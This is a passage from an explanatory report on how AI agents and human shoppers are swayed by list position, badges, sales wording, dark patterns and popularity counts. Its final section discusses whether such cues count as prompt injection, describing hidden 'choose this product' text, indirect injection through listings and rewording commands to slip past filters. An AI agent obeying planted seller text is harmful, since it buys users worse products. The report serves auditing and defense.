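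The test could also miss moderate gains. With 200 trials before and after, a product that starts with a quarter of the choices has to gain roughly 8 percentage points for the change to be statistically significant. A four-point gain would be worth a lot to most sellers, but this test would usually miss it. Each copywriter also had only one attempt, whereas a real seller can try several descriptions and keep the best.

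### Adding a sentence to a tool's description

A researcher can give an agent two copies of the same tool that differ only in their descriptions, whereas two staplers always differ in some other way. Saha and colleagues took 100 real skills from ClawHub, 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompts. They made four copies of each skill, each with one sentence added to the description. The added sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to choose it, claimed that its author kept it up to date, or claimed that it was secure and trusted.

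The researchers wrote five realistic requests for each skill with the help of a language model. For each request, the agent chose between the original skill and one altered copy, for a total of 2,000 trials per model. The altered copy won 77.6% of trials on average across four models, compared with the 50% expected if wording had no effect. It won more than 80% with Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B, so GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 averaged about 75% or less. All four styles made agents more likely to choose the altered copy, with stronger effects from exaggeration and direct instructions to choose the skill than from claims about maintenance and security.

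A rise from 50% to 77.6% corresponds to a logit coefficient of about 1.24, slightly larger than the coefficient for the "Overall Pick" badge with Claude Sonnet 4 on the ACES page. Factors other than the added sentence may explain part of the rise. In Saha and colleagues' printed examples, the altered skill also has "-pro" added to its name, and their sample trial lists it first. The altered description is also longer, and the experiment has no version with a neutral extra sentence for comparison.

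In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) built each description from a statement of function that both tools shared, an optional sales phrase or checkable specification, and neutral filler to even out the length. Wang ran every trial in both orders to control for order, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano in 11 domains and GPT-5.4-mini in three. The table shows how many percentage points each phrase or specification added to a tool's chance of selection.

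| Addition | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Claim of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Claim of expert approval | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of a good outcome | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| One checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

Using all four kinds together raised the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool from 53% to 96%, and GPT-5.4-mini's share from 47% to 90%. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, was about as effective as a single superlative. This is bad for users, who learn something about the tool only from the specification.

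Wang had set aside three more domains and tested them only once, after finalizing the analysis. The combined praise still added 35 and 31 points there. No single kind of praise had a significant effect, but the smaller sample could not reliably detect effects below about 16 points. The results are provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims.

In earlier exploratory trials, which covered more models, all five models chose sales-heavy descriptions over neutral ones in most trials, from 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. When one tool among five had a sales-heavy description, three of the four models tested chose it every time, and Claude chose it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance. These descriptions were also longer and hinted at extra capabilities, so the trials are better evidence of the effect's direction than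 of its size.

### When praise leads to the wrong tool

To measure harm to the user, an auditor has to make the praised option worse than its rival. Wang did so by giving the praised tool a limit that made it unsuitable for the request.

The effect of praise depended on the kind of limit the tool had. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, however much praise it carried. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low, the full set of praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0% to 21%. Wang made this split after seeing the data, and it is based on four domains for GPT-5.4-nano and two for GPT-5.4-mini.

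Most of the errors came from tasks in which the numbers were awkward to compare. When a request involved a 300 MB file and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. The comparison was easier for an email to 120 people, with limits of 3 and 500 recipients, and the model chose the 3-recipient tool in 0% of trials without praise and 20% with it. A builder who tests only easy comparisons could therefore miss most of the errors.

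Wang also put the limits in separate labeled fields. With praise on the weaker tool, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable one in 49% of trials when the limits were in prose and 75% when they were in fields next to the sales text. Removing the sales text raised this to 88%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 89%, 87% and 100%, so only removing the sales text helped. Without any praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose correctly in 84% of trials with prose, which suggests that it could usually compare the limits when praise didn't distract it.

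### Names, descriptions and parameters

Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent reads each tool's server name, tool name, description and list of parameters (the inputs it accepts), all written by the tool's provider. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) changed one of these four at a time, for five tasks and five 2026 models. They rotated the order of the tools and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so their results describe quick choices.

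Adding an explanation of a tool's inputs or outputs to a brief description of what it does had a clear positive effect in 21 of 30 combinations of task and model, and a clear negative effect in none. Tool names rarely mattered. When three tools for filing a software issue differed only in their names, four of the five models picked the first in 79% to 96% of trials.

Parameters had the largest effects. Models usually preferred separate inputs to a single bundled one, even though both versions could serve the request. The median coefficient among the clear parameter effects was 3.82, enough to raise a 10% chance of selection to about 84%. Input names could also have a large effect. When models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut its share of choices to 1–10%, while renaming it to "receiver" left the share at 35–51%.

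Li, Qiao and Gao suggest that "recipient_id" looks like a field for an account number, not an email address. If so, the models were reasonably guessing whether the tool could do the job. The penalty disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field, so an honest provider can easily avoid it. Real differences in function also overrode position. When the request included copying someone on the email, all five models chose the only tool with a field for that in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

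*BiasBusters* (2025) ranks the cues differently, finding that the meaning of the description is the main influence and that parameters matter less. The two results are compatible because the edits were of different sizes. Li, Qiao and Gao compared two descriptions that both stated the tool's function correctly, whereas the *BiasBusters* experiments corrupted descriptions or swapped them between tools. A builder cannot tell from either ranking which field matters most in a given registry, since that depends on how much the descriptions and parameters there vary.

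Swapping descriptions also had unpredictable effects. In one group of similar tools, swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their selection rates. In another, the least popular tool gained only modestly, while the shares of tools with unchanged descriptions also shifted. An auditor should therefore record every option's share before and after an edit, because one option's gain doesn't show which rivals lost.

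### Wording that informs, exaggerates or is false

The wording in the experiments above mixes true facts relevant to the user's goal, praise that can't be checked, and checkable claims that are false. A builder can sort a sentence by asking what observation would prove it wrong. If nothing could, the sentence is exaggeration; otherwise, the builder has to check it, or rely on someone who has, before treating it as information.

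Researchers' labels don't always match these distinctions. Saha and colleagues' "false advertising" style includes both general superlatives and a measurable claim that the tool uses the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process). A claim of regular maintenance may be true this month and false the next. An instruction to choose the tool is neither true nor false, and whether it counts as prompt injection is a separate question.

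Removing informative wording would make the agent's choices worse. It is better to obtain the same fact for every option and present it in the same form, preferably in the units of the request. The agent can then compare 5 MB and 2,000 MB with the 300 MB it needs. This also helps a seller who didn't mention that their product has the same steel base as a rival's.

Exaggeration gives agents no useful information, so registries can leave it out of what agents see. Wang recommends that registries hide sales text from agents while they choose and show it to people afterward. If agents can see this text, every provider has a reason to add praise, whatever the others do. If all providers add it, their shares of the agents' choices even out again and the effort gains them nothing. Experiments in which only one option carries praise therefore overstate how much praise would help a provider in a registry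 where everyone uses it.

Catching false claims requires verification, because a false number in a labeled field looks as credible as a true one. In an exploratory test, Wang found that adding invented statistics and endorsements to praise lowered the chance of selection by 2 points overall. This is weak evidence that models resist false claims, because three of the four models already chose the praised tool almost every time, which left little room for an increase. Wang did not test false specifications, but they would presumably have been as effective as true ones in the same words, because the models could not check the true ones.

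A builder can check some tools' claimed limits, for instance by sending a harmless file just below the stated maximum size. Claims about region and language deserve particular attention. In Wang's trials, a tool that honestly stated it covered only the United States was never chosen for a forecast in Nairobi, so its provider would have had much to gain by claiming worldwide coverage.

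## Comparing the agent with human choosers

People who shop without an agent also respond to position, badges and wording, so whoever approves an agent will want to know whether outsiders can sway it more easily than the person it replaces. This varies by cue and depends heavily on the task.

Behavioral scientists call the arrangement of options, defaults and labels that a person faces when choosing *choice architecture*. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture meant to steer a choice without forbidding options or materially changing incentives. Moving a hotel up a list is a nudge, but cutting its price is not.

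### How position affects people

The travel site Expedia once showed some visitors hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Ursu used these random orderings to separate the effect of position from hotel quality, much as ACES does for AI models. The data cover 166,036 searches, about a third of them in random order.

People clicked more often on hotels placed higher in the list. In an earlier dissertation on the same data, Ursu estimates that a place among the first five raised the chance of a click by 6.2 percentage points over a place below the twentieth, while places six to ten raised it by 2.7 points. Position made almost no difference to whether a click led to a booking. About 6.7% of clicks in the random lists did, and the difference between the top five places and those below the twentieth was 0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.28. Ursu concludes that a ranking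 changes which hotels people look at by saving them effort, but does not change how much they value a hotel.

Expedia's normal ranking puts hotels that people like near the top, and higher hotels got more clicks and more bookings per click. A builder who takes the human benchmark from ordinary sales data will therefore overstate how much position influences people. The data from the random lists are also limited, because Expedia released only searches with at least one click and oversampled those that ended in a booking.

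The position people favor depends on the type of display. According to the review *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, the first name on a ballot has the advantage, items at both ends of a restaurant menu do well, and people favor bottles in the middle of supermarket shelves. Miller and Krosnick (1998) attribute the ballot advantage to fading attention and a tendency to settle for the first acceptable name.

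Position can strongly affect people's choices when they have nothing else to go on. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) asked 142 people to taste two to five wines and name their favorite, but each person's glasses all held the same wine. Of the 32 people who tasted two glasses, about 69% preferred the first. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 82%.

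In the longer sequences, the last glass also did well, mainly among people who knew about wine. Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results by proposing that the taster compares each new glass with the current favorite, and that the favorite wins 70% of the time. With four glasses of the same wine, the first has to win three comparisons, so its chance of being chosen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The second has to beat the first and then win twice (15%), the third has to beat the current favorite and then win once (21%), and the last only has to beat the current favorite (30%).

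Later studies found one or the other of these advantages, so there is no single human position effect to compare an agent with. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) found that the last whisky did best in long tastings. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of a televised baking contest favored the first dish in blind tests.

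### How badges and other nudges affect people

Experiments on badges have given less precise results. Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026), in *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, studied labels such as "Amazon's Choice". They tracked more than 200,000 search results over 50 days and varied the badge in an experiment while people shopped in their usual surroundings. Showing the badge tended to raise clicks and additions to the cart, while hiding it or moving it to another product tended to lower them. The estimates were uncertain, which Lill and colleagues consider natural on a page where the badge competes with rank, ratings and fast delivery.

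A badge can also make people search more. *The Value of Platform Endorsement* (Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht, 2024) reports this effect for endorsements in a field experiment on a freelance platform. The agent in ACES could not have searched more, because it saw only one page.

People can also give an attribute too much weight. In the salience theory of the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, a buyer compares each of a product's two attributes with its average across the products on offer. The buyer gives full weight to the attribute that differs proportionally more from its average and multiplies the other by a factor δ below 1.

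Suppose one bottle of wine is worth $40 to a buyer and another $28, and δ is 0.7. A shop sells them for $20 and $10. The prices differ proportionally more than the values, so price gets full weight and value is multiplied by δ. The better bottle scores 0.7 × 40 − 20 = 8 and the cheaper one scores 0.7 × 28 − 10 = 9.6, so the buyer takes the cheaper one. A restaurant sells the same bottles for $35 and $25. There the values differ proportionally more, so value gets full weight and price is multiplied by δ. The better bottle scores 15.5 and the cheaper one 10.5, so the buyer takes the better one. Without the weighting, value minus price is $2 higher for the better bottle in both places. A platform could therefore shift a choice by changing only which prices appear together.

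Mertens and colleagues (2022) also estimated the average effect of nudges in general, combining 455 effects from 214 publications. *How effective is nudging? #2* quotes their average as a Cohen's d of 0.45. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results. For a choice that half of people would make without a nudge, a d of 0.45 corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 69%.

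Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out null ones, probably accounts for much of that average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data and found no evidence for nudging after adjusting for this bias. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem by collecting every trial that two large American nudge units had run, mostly for government agencies. Those trials moved behavior by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Selective publication explained most of the gap.

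The behavioral science blog Data Colada argues that any such average is meaningless because the interventions it pools have little in common. This objection also applies to the corrected average, and Maier and colleagues address it in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. The dispute makes a general human average a poor baseline for judging an agent, since people shift by almost nothing or by nearly 20 points depending on the estimate used. A fair comparison must test people and agents with the same cue on the same options.

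### Seventeen models and thirty people on the same products

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, come closest to this. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts and edits web pages before they reach the agent. They used it to run more than 80,000 trials with 17 models in a mock shop.

In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add the best product to the cart. It read the pages as text, without pictures. The products in each of the 50 pairs were from the same category, with customer ratings at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices at most 50% apart. ABxLab added one sentence under the title of the first product, the second product or neither. The ten sentences included "This product is a best seller!" and a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick.

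The 50 pairs, ten sentences and three placements make 1,500 combinations. Thirty people recruited online made 50 choices each, which covered the same 1,500. The researchers also tested the models, but not the people, on new pairs with equal ratings, and then on those pairs with the prices made equal too.

The table shows the results for people and nine of the models. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the two products' chances of being chosen, so an effect of *e* points means the favored product is chosen (100 + *e*)/2 percent of the time. For example, people's order effect of 4.0 points is a split of 52 to 48. A negative figure in the first column means the chooser favored the product it viewed second.

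| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | 43.1 | 21.2 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
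| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −21.1 | 20.6 | 34.3 | −4.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Some models shifted far more than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the product with the added sentence about 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product about 94% of the time, regardless of ratings, prices or added sentences. On average across the models, the Wirecutter sentence had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim. The Wirecutter sentence also seems to account for most of the effect on people.

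The models responded mostly to which product was better on an attribute, and much less to how much better it was. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut had little effect. This differs from salience theory, which gives the size of the gap a central role. However, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product grew from 30.2 to 93.2 points when the ratings were equal, which fits the theory's idea that an attribute gains weight when the products no longer differ on the others.

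### Whether the models were easier to sway

Cherep and colleagues' figures for the added sentences do not support their claim that the models' biases exceeded human susceptibility on every dimension they measured. On the pairs that people saw, nine of the 17 models shifted less than people did. The median model shifted by 8.8 points, compared with 9.9 for people. The mean across models was higher, at 14.8, because five models shifted by 30 points or more.

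The human figure of 9.9 points is also imprecise. It is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 20 points. GPT-5 and o3 fall on either side of the human figure and may not differ from people. Claude Sonnet 4 and the other models near 30 points clearly shifted more than people did.

The evidence on order is weaker still. The median model's order effect, ignoring direction, was 10.0 points, compared with 4.0 for people, but only four of the 17 estimates differed significantly from zero. Ignoring direction also inflates the models' median, because random error in either direction then counts as an effect.

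The most striking figures come from pairs with equal ratings and prices, which people never saw. On these pairs, o3's response to the added sentence rose from 7.7 to 48.4 points, and people might have shown a similar jump. The nearest human evidence is the wine tasting, where the gap between the first and second of two identical glasses was 37.5 points in the table's units. Ten of the 17 models had a smaller order effect than this on the pairs with equal ratings and prices, although most of them favored the second product. Tasting wine is too different from reading product pages to settle the question, but the result suggests that people's 4.0 points were due to the pairs they saw at least as much as to the people themselves.

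Some of the added sentences change the terms of the sale, so they are not nudges as defined above. Free shipping saves money, a free second item has some value, and a ban on returns is a drawback. Including these sentences doesn't make the comparison unfair, because people and models received the same ten, but it does change what a larger response means. An agent that takes free shipping into account when a hurried person would overlook it has done its job better.

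An agent can still overrate a real benefit. Few people need two mirrors, yet "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" shifted the models' choices between mirrors by 45 points. The offer had more effect on consumables such as cheese and cookies than on most durable goods, as it should. A builder who repeats the test should report sentences that change the terms of sale separately from those that only praise the product.

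People and models differed most in their response to ratings, which are a product attribute. Fourteen models favored the higher-rated product by more than 30 points, while people favored it by 5.0. Relying on ratings is a different problem from being swayed by a label, but it isn't necessarily good judgment. Customer ratings are a weak guide to quality, and in one of the paper's examples a rating rests on just two reviews.

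We can compare people with models by dividing the effect of a cue by the effect of an attribute, as with the price equivalents for ACES. People responded to the added sentence about twice as strongly as to a higher rating, while every model responded more strongly to the rating. The ratio of the sentence's effect to the price effect was about 1.05 for people, 1.14 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.93 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for GPT-5. The human ratios are rough, because neither the rating effect nor the price effect was distinguishable from zero. The results do suggest that people were less responsive than the models to everything on the page, including the facts.

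These cues likely affect people less than the agent partly because people want different things. If half of them prefer small headphones and half prefer large ones, ratings and added sentences decide fewer of their choices, and the average effect shrinks. A single model's preferences vary less, even across 1,500 runs. People may also pay little attention when choosing products they will not receive, which weakens every effect. The difference could therefore arise even if people are no better than the agent at seeing through a sales phrase.

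We also can't assume that results for pairs carry over to longer lists. GPT-5 favored the first product by 16.7 points in pairs but disfavored it by 30.8 points in a smaller test with 20 sets of three products and no human participants. DeepSeek R1 showed almost no order effect in pairs but disfavored the first product by 37.4 points in the sets of three.

### Where position swayed people more

Two studies with longer lists found the opposite of what Cherep and colleagues report about the effect of order. Wadi and Ma also compared their agents' shopping sessions with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and rank had less effect on which ones they inspected. Only the agents neglected listings in the middle of the list.

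These results concern inspection, the stage at which position had its whole effect on Expedia's human visitors. With agents, position can also affect the final choice. Because of its place in the list, a seller may lose a human customer who never opens its page, or lose a sale to an agent that has read the page. A test that measures only one of these stages can find either people or agents more affected by position.

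In the second study, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people sampled unknown songs and could download them. In the new version, each agent received an invented listener's age, country and musical tastes. It saw the titles of 48 songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order, with no information about what others had chosen.

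Most models picked almost evenly from all 48 positions in the list. Only two small ones, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, modestly favored early positions. People in the original experiment, who also saw a single list in random order, strongly favored the songs near the top. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people lack the mental resources to go through 48 songs. People could also stop whenever they liked, and sampled fewer than four songs on average, whereas the agents had to pick exactly four.

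The same models were much more sensitive than people to a different cue, the popularity of each song. In some groups, each title appeared with its number of recommendations from earlier agents. The researchers compared the songs' shares of recommendations in these groups with their shares in the group without counts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are the same and grows as they differ more. With counts shown and titles in random order, the divergence averaged about nine times the human figure. When the most recommended songs were also listed first, it was about four times the human figure.

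Early choices then predicted later ones more strongly for the models than for people. With counts shown in random order, the correlation between songs' shares among the first 30 choosers and their shares among everyone after them was 0.32 for people and between 0.76 and 0.98 for the models. In 15 of 16 groups, people's later choices also moved back toward the songs people liked without counts, but most models showed no consistent correction. A tool author who fakes a few hundred early downloads could therefore gain more from agents than from people, even in a registry that does not sort by downloads.

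Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark because the comparison has weaknesses. People listened to real songs and could download them, while the agents read the lyrics of newly generated songs and recommended them. Each group of agents also consisted of copies of one model, which makes imitation more likely to build up.

When songs are listed with the most popular first, part of people's apparent response to popularity may be a response to position, because people favor the top of a list anyway. Hashemi and colleagues propose listing the least popular songs first. A chooser who prefers the top of the list would then pick unpopular songs, while one who follows the popularity counts would choose from further down. A builder can run the same check on a tool registry by reversing its sort order while keeping the download counts visible.

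### Dark patterns

Some websites go beyond nudging and use *dark patterns*, interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into doing what the designer wants, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a donation to an order. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested six agents and 200 people on 700 web tasks with dark patterns. They generated 600 of the tasks and took the other 100 from real websites. Every pattern was avoidable, and nobody told the people to expect one.

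On the generated tasks, the dark pattern worked on people in 31.0% of attempts and on the agents in 59.6% to 78.5%. On the real websites, the figures were 33.4% for people and 55.0% to 71.4% for the agents. Without the patterns, both people and agents completed almost every generated task. The table shows how often each kind of pattern worked on the generated tasks.

| Kind of dark pattern | Example | People | Six agents |
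|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra item already in the cart | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Urgency | A countdown or a claim of low stock | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Misdirection | A bright button or a trick question | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Social proof | "X people are viewing this item" | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
| Obstruction | A subscription that is hard to cancel | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
| Forced action | An account that seems compulsory | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |

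Only one agent, built on OpenAI's o3, did better than people in any category, and it did so only in resisting sneaking, the kind of pattern that adds extra charges. People are evidently bad at noticing those charges too. The gap between agents and people was widest for social proof, the kind of pattern closest to a popularity badge.

Urgency worked on the agents in at least half of attempts, although the scarcity badge in ACES had little effect or made models less likely to choose the product. The form of the cue may explain the difference, since a dark pattern can be a pop-up window with a button rather than a small label. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the pop-up as marketing and chose another air fryer. With a large one, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the message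 as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B.

More capable models won't necessarily close the gap with humans. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, dark patterns worked on the smallest model in 38.5% of attempts and on the largest in 73.7%. The largest model also completed more tasks (38.6% against 11.7%), so the smallest may have avoided some patterns only because it went off course before reaching them. Hashemi and colleagues found the reverse for popularity counts, with models that scored higher on general benchmarks being less sensitive to them. GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list put popular songs first.

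When Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to GPT-4o's instructions, the patterns' success rate fell from 78.5% to 59.6%. The lower rate is still almost twice the rate for people who had received no warning.

### Task differences that could reconcile the results

The studies' results conflict less when we account for the tasks each study gave people and agents. The last column of the table gives the most plausible reason for each result, but none of the studies tested these reasons directly.

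| Comparison | Cue | Who shifted more | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherep and colleagues, two products | Order | Most models, but with uncertain estimates | A person can easily read two listings |
| Cherep and colleagues, two products | Added sentence | 8 of 17 models | People's tastes differ, and some models decided almost entirely by rating |
| Wadi and Ma, search results | Rank, when inspecting | People | Opening another page costs a person more effort |
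| Hashemi and colleagues, 48 songs | Place in a random list | People | A person tires of a long list |
| Hashemi and colleagues, 48 songs | Recommendation counts | Models | The agents had less to judge the songs by |
| Cuvin and colleagues, web tasks | Dark patterns | Agents, with one exception | People know these tricks from experience |

The effort of reading explains much of the disagreement about position effects. A person spends time and attention on every additional option, so the human position effect should grow with the length of the list. A model that receives the whole list at once doesn't have this added effort, so its position effect has to come from something else, such as its training. When an agent has to open pages one by one, its situation is more like a person's, and Wadi and Ma found a rank effect in that setting.

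People bring their own tastes to a vague task such as finding the best product, but an agent that knows nothing about the user has only the page to go on, so a label can decide its choice. Cherep and colleagues found that a one-sentence description of the user's priorities changed the models' choices drastically. An agent that knows its user well may therefore compare better with people than these experiments suggest.

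To compare a particular agent with people, an auditor should give both the same pages, the same request and the same information about the user. Some pairs of options should have equal ratings and prices, because cues affected the models most in those cases. Ideally, the people should receive what they choose, so that they have a reason to pay attention.

Comparing an agent with people can take thousands of choices. In a choice between two products, the standard error of an effect is about 100/√n percentage points for n independent choices. If the true effect on people is 10 points, it takes about 800 choices to show that they respond at all. If the effect on the agent is 15 points, it takes about 6,300 choices from each side to show that the agent is easier to sway. If each person makes several choices, those choices are not fully independent, so the human side needs more.

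Even an agent that matches the human average can be easier to exploit than people are. A seller can run thousands of trials on the same model that customers use, keep whichever wording works best, and then use it on every customer of that model. Cherep and colleagues argue that regulations based on how much a cue sways people may understate the risk when agents respond more strongly and more predictably.

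## Deciding whether a salience cue is a prompt injection

A seller who tests thousands of wordings on an agent and keeps the most effective one could be seen as marketing a product or as attacking a computer system. Whether this counts as prompt injection determines who has to deal with it. Security teams buy filters for prompt injection and report incidents of it, so a cue that falls outside the term may be nobody's responsibility. Several definitions are in use, and they disagree about most salience cues.

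### What the definitions require

The term "prompt injection" comes from Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which describes programs that add a stranger's text to the developer's instructions. In one example, a translation program was given text containing an instruction to ignore its directions and print something else, and it did. Willison compared this with SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. The mechanism, untrusted text joined to a trusted prompt, could cover text of any kind, but all of Willison's examples are commands, so both sides of the later dispute can cite the post in support.

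Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to third parties in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In *indirect* prompt injection, an attacker who never interacts with the application directly plants prompts in data that it is likely to retrieve, such as a product listing.

The strictest definitions require an instruction. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, reserve the term for imperative directives in retrieved documents and treat misleading emphasis on true statements as a separate class of attack. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, also described prompt injection as attackers hiding malicious instructions in websites and emails. His statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, lists biasing an agent's opinion while it shops as one possible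 aim. Stuckey's wording therefore covers the harm that salience cues do, but only when an instruction causes it.

Other definitions concern how an application mixes its sources. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre faults designs in which developers join their instructions to untrusted content and then trust the answer as if the model kept the two apart. A database can separate commands from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from everything it has read, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also refers to untrusted input joined to a prompt from a more trusted party.

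The broadest definitions of prompt injection compare the model's behavior with what someone intended. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the main risks in language model applications. An earlier version of its prompt injection entry, *LLM01*, required an attacker whose crafted input makes the model "unknowingly execute the attacker's intentions". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the new edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), defines prompt injection as input that alters the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, and that this input may come from a legitimate user. *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, still requires a malicious prompt but says only that such prompts "often" try to replace the model's instructions.

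OWASP's list is narrower than that wording suggests. It has a separate entry for weaknesses in similarity search, which finds documents close in meaning to a query. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, these weaknesses are not prompt injection because they do not exploit the model's instruction-following. If that is the criterion, a badge or a position in a list also falls outside the prompt injection entry.

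The developer's intent is also a poor standard for an agent that chooses among options. If a shop intends its own agent to favor sponsored goods, a bad purchase caused by a "Sponsored" listing is not an injection under OWASP's wording. The user's goal is a better standard. A cue makes the agent depart from that goal when the agent picks an option that serves the user worse than the one it would have picked without the cue.

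### Five cues under three definitions

The table applies each requirement to five cues.

| Cue | Contains an instruction? | Untrusted content changes the choice? | Departs from the user's goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top rank bought by a seller | No | Yes, if the agent favors that position | Only if a better option loses |
| Honest badge | No | Yes, if the agent gives it weight | No, unless the agent overrates it |
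| Fake badge | No | Yes, if the agent gives it weight | Only if a better option loses |
| "Choose this product" in hidden text | Yes | Yes, if the agent obeys | Only if a better option loses |
| True sentence moved to the top | No | Yes, if the agent gives it more weight there | Only if a better option loses |

A seller who buys the top rank changes where the listing appears but not what it says. The order is still untrusted content, like the seller's text, because the platform sets it and neither the user nor an independent builder controls the platform. If the agent picks the top product because of its rank and that product is as good as the rest, the user loses nothing, although a rival seller does. A builder can test whether the order makes the user worse off by showing the agent the same page in another order and comparing the two picks on price, rating and whatever else the user asked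 for.

A definition of prompt injection based on content alone cannot distinguish a real badge from a forged one. A forged "Overall Pick" badge that looked like the real one would have swayed the models in ACES just as strongly, and only someone who checked with the issuer could tell the two apart.

Hidden text that says "choose this product" is the only case that can meet every definition, but the definitions differ on whether the text must affect the agent. Under a definition that requires only an instruction, the listing contains an injection even if the agent ignores the text or the product was the best option anyway. OWASP's wording requires an effect, so it excludes failed attempts. That makes it suitable for auditing the agent's choices but not for a security log, which has to include failed attempts.

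Moving a true sentence is the most ambiguous case. An editor might put battery life in the first line because readers look for it, and a competitor might make the same edit to push another fact out of sight. MITRE's definition of prompt injection depends on whether the edit was malicious, which an agent can't tell from the page.

### Narrow or broad

The main reason to define prompt injection narrowly is that a shopping agent has to let sellers' text influence it. Prices, battery life and honest badges are all untrusted content that changes the agent's choice, and a filter that removed all such content would leave nothing to compare. But no seller has the authority to tell a buyer's agent what to do, so the agent can ignore every command in a listing without first working out whether the product is good.

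Several defenses rely on this difference. Some developers train models to rank instructions from the developer and the user above anything in retrieved text. Others mark retrieved text as data or run detectors for wording addressed to the model. These defenses have a clear target only if an injection contains an instruction. The narrow definition is also easier to apply, since a person can often label a text by reading it. Deciding whether a choice departed from the user's goal requires a second run without the cue and a judgment about which option was better.

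The distinction between instructions and statements is less clear than this suggests. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. One way is to turn it into a statement, such as "Careful buyers always end up with this model", which gives no order but has the same purpose as "choose this model". Ordinary advertising copy is also full of imperatives meant for people, such as "Order today", and a detector that looks only at grammar would flag them all.

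The broad view focuses on the user, who gets the wrong product either way. In Saha and colleagues' trials, an agent that ignored direct instructions to choose a skill would still have been vulnerable to the exaggeration.

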